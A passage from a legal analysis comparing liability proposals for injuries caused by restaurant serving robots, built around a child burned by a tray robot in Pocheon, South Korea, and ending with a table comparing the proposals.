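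The seven-year pause might also be shorter for robots, because a robot maker can change its software within weeks, while an implant maker needs a new device and the FDA's permission. Medical device companies delayed partly because they feared that plaintiffs would use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Robot makers have the same concern in California, where courts admit evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases.

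Higher liability costs could also raise robot rents and lead restaurants to go back to waiters and carts. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study finding that strict liability for small aircraft increased the accident rate, because it made new planes more expensive and people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Guerra and colleagues expect machine error to do society far less harm than human carelessness. If so, discouraging robots would cause more accidents than it prevents. That may well be true of driving, but nobody knows whether it is true of serving hot soup, because there are no counts of how often waiters scald customers.

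## Proposals for a different rule

Besides manufacturer residual liability, lawyers and legislators have proposed several rules for robot accidents. A good rule would compensate the injured customer, put the cost on whoever could have prevented the accident, and be affordable for a small restaurant. Affordability matters because many owners have no easy alternative to robots. South Korean shops are adopting robots and self-service because they can't find suitable staff and wages are rising, according to CNA's *South Korean shops turn to robots, self-service to escape labour woes* (2026).

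### Leaving tort law as it is

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that courts already have the tools they need, and that legislatures often do harm when they write rules for a single technology. In one of the main examples, courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to elevators, but legislatures added detailed statutes, some of them odd. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson fears that AI statutes would likewise lock in early designs and favour the big companies that help to write them.

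Judges have sometimes set stricter rules for new machines, including elevators. In *Treadwell v. Whittier* (1889), California's supreme court held that a business carrying people in its elevator owes them the utmost care, the same duty a railway owes its passengers.

This proposal would not change the outcome of the Korean burn case. The family has a good claim against the restaurant over the open bowls and a less certain one against the maker. A collision that nobody can explain is more difficult. Dickinson admits that the usual tests are hard to apply when the cause lies in a neural network, and says courts could infer negligence from the accident, apply true strict liability, or adopt Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to compare an algorithm's performance with that of people and other algorithms. They could also leave the loss with the injured person, since someone who cannot prove a wrong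 has no claim. Dickinson thinks private insurance handles such losses more efficiently.

That last response is the weakest part of the argument. Health insurance may pay for skin grafts, but it seldom pays for pain or a scar. It also gives the restaurant and the maker no reason to prevent the next accident unless the insurer can recover from them, and the insurer would have no more proof than the customer. Dickinson's better reply is that judges can move to strict liability if unexplained accidents become common. But they can do so only in cases that reach them, and judgments on service robots are still very rare.

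### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on the liability of those who operate AI systems. Its draft covers the "frontend operator", who has some control over the system's risk and also benefits from its use, such as a restaurant with a tray robot. It also covers the "backend operator", who continuously defines the system's features and provides essential support, unless product liability law already applies to that company. The operators would be jointly liable and would divide the cost according to how much control each had.

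An operator of a high-risk system would have to pay even if it had been careful, and could avoid liability only by proving force majeure. The operator would also have to carry liability insurance. Compensation for death or injury could not exceed 2 million euros, and an injured person would have 30 years to sue.

It is unclear whether a tray robot would count as high-risk. The recitals contrast systems that endanger random strangers, such as people in a public square, with systems that involve specific people who have usually consented, such as a sales demonstration in a small shop. A diner chooses to enter the restaurant but may not have consented to the robot. The first draft by Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the resolution, listed autonomous robots and cleaning devices for public places as high-risk.

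Operators of all other systems would be liable only for fault, but the court would presume it. To avoid liability, a restaurant would have to prove that it had chosen a suitable robot for the task, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed the updates. If the Pocheon accident fell under these rules, the restaurant would struggle to show that a robot with open trays was suitable for boiling soup. If the robot were on the high-risk list, the restaurant's insurer would pay whether or not the robot was suitable, but the family would probably be compensated in either case.

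The main objection is the price of insurance. The European Parliament acknowledged that insurers lack data on AI accidents and that this uncertainty could push premiums too high. The earlier invented example suggests that premiums could still be modest. In that example, a robot with covered trays caused $100 of harm a year, so an insurer that added 50 percent for its own costs would charge $150, a little over 1 percent of a $12,000 annual rental. If the true harm were ten times higher, the premium would be $1,500 and some owners would go back to carts, which might well be the better choice at that level of harm.

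A restaurant would also have to pay for software errors that it can't correct. It could recover from the maker only if the robot was defective and the supply contract allowed it, so the maker's incentive to improve safety would depend partly on whether restaurants and their insurers favoured safer models. The Commission never proposed the regulation, and its later proposal for an AI Liability Directive kept fault liability.

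### Treating the robot as an employee

Mitchell (2018) reports in *Liability in robotics* that the US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, part of the country's main business lobby, has suggested that courts may borrow the liability rules for employees or pets.

An employer is generally liable when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, however well it chose and trained that employee. A diner scalded by a waiter only has to show that the waiter was careless, while a diner scalded by a robot has to show that a manager was at fault or the machine was defective. Treating the robot like an employee would remove this difference. In the Pocheon case, a court would ask what a careful waiter would have done with a bowl of boiling soup and a small boy looking the other way. A waiter could have stopped, lifted the tray or called out. The restaurant would probably lose, unless the boy turned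 into the robot's path too late for anyone to react.

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) notes that an autonomous machine controls how it completes a task, and compares this to the way courts distinguish independent contractors from employees. Businesses are generally not liable for a contractor's carelessness, so a restaurant could use the comparison to argue that it is not liable when its robot injures a customer. A court could answer that the restaurant cannot delegate its duty to keep its premises safe.

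Abbott rejects making owners liable because they are often the most likely victims and because makers are best placed to improve the product. The first reason fits self-driving cars much better than restaurants, where the injured person is usually a diner. The second is harder to answer, since a restaurant would be paying for injuries caused by blind spots in someone else's software. But a restaurant already pays for injuries caused by a waiter's poor eyesight, and it can hardly recover that money from anyone. If a robot caused the injury, the restaurant could at least try to recover the money from the maker. Its existing liability policy would probably cover the claim, as it covers spills by staff.

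### Treating the robot as an animal

The effect of the animal analogy depends on which country's animal law a court borrows. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if the keeper knew that particular animal was dangerous. Many American states have replaced that rule with strict liability for dog bites. The traditional rule, applied to robots, would help the Pocheon family only if the restaurant knew of earlier collisions. The supplier, which may receive data from thousands of robots, could know far more about the danger than the restaurant.

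German law makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable, but lets someone who keeps an animal for business avoid liability by proving proper care. A serving robot would fall into the second category. Article 759 of the Korean Civil Act gives the same defence to anyone in possession of an animal. If a Korean court applied that article to the robot by analogy, the restaurant would have to prove that it took proper care, and the open bowls would make this difficult.

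Unlike a dog, a robot has a maker who designs its behaviour and can change it, and a rule that holds keepers liable does nothing to influence that maker. Defenders can reply that an injured customer could still bring a product liability claim against the maker. The European Parliament also cited animals and cars as examples of risks for which many countries already impose strict liability. But a legislature that wants strict liability or a presumption of fault can enact it without comparing robots to animals. The comparison adds little, and it invites arguments about whether a robot is more like a pet or a working animal.

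### Judging the robot as a person once it is safer than people

Abbott would relax the maker's liability to encourage automation. Abbott notes that courts judge a person's mistake by negligence but may apply strict liability when a machine makes the same mistake. Suppose a human driver kills one person per 100 million miles and a computer one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20. Abbott concludes that once machines are safer than people, wider use can matter more than further improvement.

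Under Abbott's proposal, a maker that proved its machine safer on average than a person would be liable only if the machine acted carelessly by the standard of a reasonable person. The court would judge the machine's act and ignore its design. Ordinary product law would still cover equipment that doesn't take over a human task. In Abbott's example, if a computer-operated crane drops a steel frame in the wrong place, the court compares it with a human operator. If a crane tips over, the maker remains strictly liable. By the same reasoning, the court would compare a tray robot that fails to stop with a human worker, but ordinary product law would cover injuries caused by its open trays.

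In the Pocheon case, the maker would first have to prove that its robots are safer than waiters, even though figures on waiters are lacking. Suppose waiters seriously burn one customer per million deliveries. A maker would need about 3 million deliveries without a serious burn to be 95 percent confident that its robots are safer. A fleet of 120 robots, each making 25,000 deliveries a year, would take one year to do that. Makers could therefore gather the evidence on robots fairly quickly if restaurants reported every burn, but someone would still have to study waiters.

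If the maker succeeded, the result would again depend on which press account is right. If the robot kept approaching the boy, it did worse than a careful waiter would have, and the maker would pay. If the boy walked into the robot, a careful waiter might have collided with him too, and the family would have to base its claim on the open trays or sue the restaurant.

The strongest objection is that injured customers would give up a legal right so that other people might be safer. Abbott answers that most people would rather avoid an injury than improve their odds of compensation. That is less reassuring for families with small children, because Abbott's test uses the overall accident rate. A maker could qualify even if its robot was bad at detecting small children and injured them more often than waiters do. Abbott replies that a court would probably find such a robot negligent in those situations.

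The legal difference between people and machines is also smaller than it seems, because American design defect claims already resemble negligence claims. Under Abbott's test, a diner could show a jury the video and ask whether a careful waiter would have stopped. A reform meant to help manufacturers could therefore also help some diners.

Small restaurants would pay nothing extra at first, because Abbott would leave liability with the maker and its suppliers. Later, Abbott would hold people to the standard of the safer computer. A restaurant with only human waiters would then pay for spills that a robot would have avoided, even if the waiter was as careful as a person could be.

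### Safe harbours for monitoring, stopping and patching

Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, argues that existing rules work badly when designers cannot foresee what a robot will do, because a court cannot easily decide how much care a company owed. Rachum-Twaig would set the level of care in advance through three duties: to monitor robots for abnormal behaviour, to build in an emergency stop, and to keep supporting and patching the software. Each duty would fall on the company best placed to perform it, and a court would presume negligence if that company failed to do so. A company that met its duties would not face strict product liability, and the customer would have to prove negligence.

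The monitoring idea comes from cybersecurity, where software flags unusual activity even when it has no description of the attack. If a robot that normally stops half a metre from people began stopping at 20 centimetres, the system could raise an alarm before anyone was hurt. The company would also have to warn people at risk.

These duties would have done little for the boy in Pocheon. If a waiter takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press a button, a robot moving at one metre per second travels 1.5 metres before it begins to brake. None of the duties concerns lids. Rachum-Twaig also requires the emergency stop at the design stage, so a maker could comply by installing a switch that no employee can find, which seems to have been the problem at the Cupertino restaurant. If the supplier had met all three duties, the boy's family could lose its product liability claim and be worse off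 than today.

Rachum-Twaig would apply the framework only to behaviour that strains existing law and leave everything else to current rules. Spilled soup is foreseeable, so the claim over the open bowls would survive. But makers would have a reason to describe every collision as unforeseeable, and courts would have to rule on that before considering the injury. The proposal's best feature is that its monitoring records would also make carelessness easier to prove. The cost to a small restaurant would be low, since suppliers already collect much of the data. The restaurant would mainly have to keep the robot connected and train its staff to stop it.

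### A compensation fund paid for by industry

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for certain robots and a compensation fund. Makers that contributed would have limited liability, and a public register would link each robot to its fund, as Rachum-Twaig recounts. By 2020 Parliament opposed a publicly financed EU fund and recommended special national funds only for exceptional cases, such as an accident with very many victims.

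Article 8(5) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive permits national schemes to compensate victims who have no solvent defendant, preferably without public revenue, which in practice suggests a levy on the industry. Countries may go further because, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, the Directive does not cover compensation schemes outside liability law, such as social security and insurance. Some member states already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective.

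A scheme limited to Article 8(5) would help a diner whose restaurant had ordered its robot directly from a factory abroad and then closed. It would not have helped in Pocheon, because the restaurant there is insured. A broader no-fault fund could pay the boy's family within weeks, without a dispute over who was paying attention.

Such a fund need not be expensive. At the invented burn rates used earlier, South Korea's roughly 8,000 serving robots would cause six serious burns a year. At $80,000 per burn, plus 20 percent for administration, the fund would need $576,000 a year, or $72 per robot. Minor injuries would add to the cost. Since 1988, the United States has financed compensation for vaccine injuries by taxing each dose 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Abbott cites research suggesting that the scheme encouraged vaccine development by protecting makers from liability.

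The main objection is that a flat levy, like a flat insurance premium, does not reward a restaurant for using lids. Rachum-Twaig cites a similar concern that no-fault car insurance may increase accidents because drivers have less to fear. A fund could address this by charging more for models with worse records and recovering its payments from careless companies, though each recovery would bring back some of the legal expense the fund was meant to avoid. Rachum-Twaig also doubts that no-fault schemes can work when the designer, operator and user are in different countries. This is a serious problem for software, but a tray robot stays in one dining room, and the state can collect the levy from the importer or rental firm.

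### Legal personhood for robots

The 2017 resolution also asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots themselves responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year. By 2020 the European Parliament had dropped the idea, reasoning that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system.

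Making the robot a legal person would not help the family in Pocheon unless the robot had money. If the court awarded them $80,000 against it, they might be able to seize only the used robot. Abbott writes that computers own no property and that the threat of liability does not influence them as it might a person. A restaurant or maker could also use the robot's separate legal status to protect its own assets, much as a business can use a company with no assets to avoid liability.

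Supporters of legal personhood for robots can point out that companies are legal persons although they have no minds. If the law required each robot to hold enough capital or insurance, an injured customer would have a single defendant and could ignore any dispute between the restaurant and the manufacturer. But the money would come from the insurance, which a legislature can require without making the robot a person. Joint liability already gives the customer one solvent company to pursue. Rachum-Twaig would postpone the question of robot personhood for a decade or more.

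### The proposals compared

The table assumes that every other claim the customer has today stays in place unless the proposal removes it.

| Proposal | Does the customer get paid? | Does the party able to prevent the accident bear its cost? | Can a small restaurant afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave tort law as it is | Usually for open soup, often not for an unexplained collision | Only if the customer can prove fault or a defect | Yes, with ordinary insurance |
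| Strict liability and compulsory insurance | Yes for listed robots, otherwise unless the restaurant proves its care | The restaurant does, the maker only through recourse or lost sales | Probably, if serious injuries are rare |
| Robot as employee | Yes, if a careful waiter would have avoided the accident | The restaurant does, the maker only through recourse | Yes, much as it insures against waiters' mistakes |
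| Robot as animal | Depends on whether the law requires knowledge of the danger, presumes fault or is strict | The restaurant does, the maker hardly at all | Probably |
| Reasonable-person test for safer robots | Yes, if a careful waiter would have avoided the accident | The maker does, for careless acts by the robot | Yes at first, but later a burden on restaurants without robots |
| Safe harbours | Yes if a company neglected its duties, otherwise only with proof of carelessness | Yes for monitoring and patching, no for lids | Yes |
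| Industry fund | Yes under a no-fault scheme, rarely under Article 8(5) | Only if the levy reflects risk or the fund recovers its payments | Yes, at about $72 a robot in the example |
| Legal personhood | Only up to the robot's own capital or insurance | No | Yes, unless the law requires a large capital deposit |
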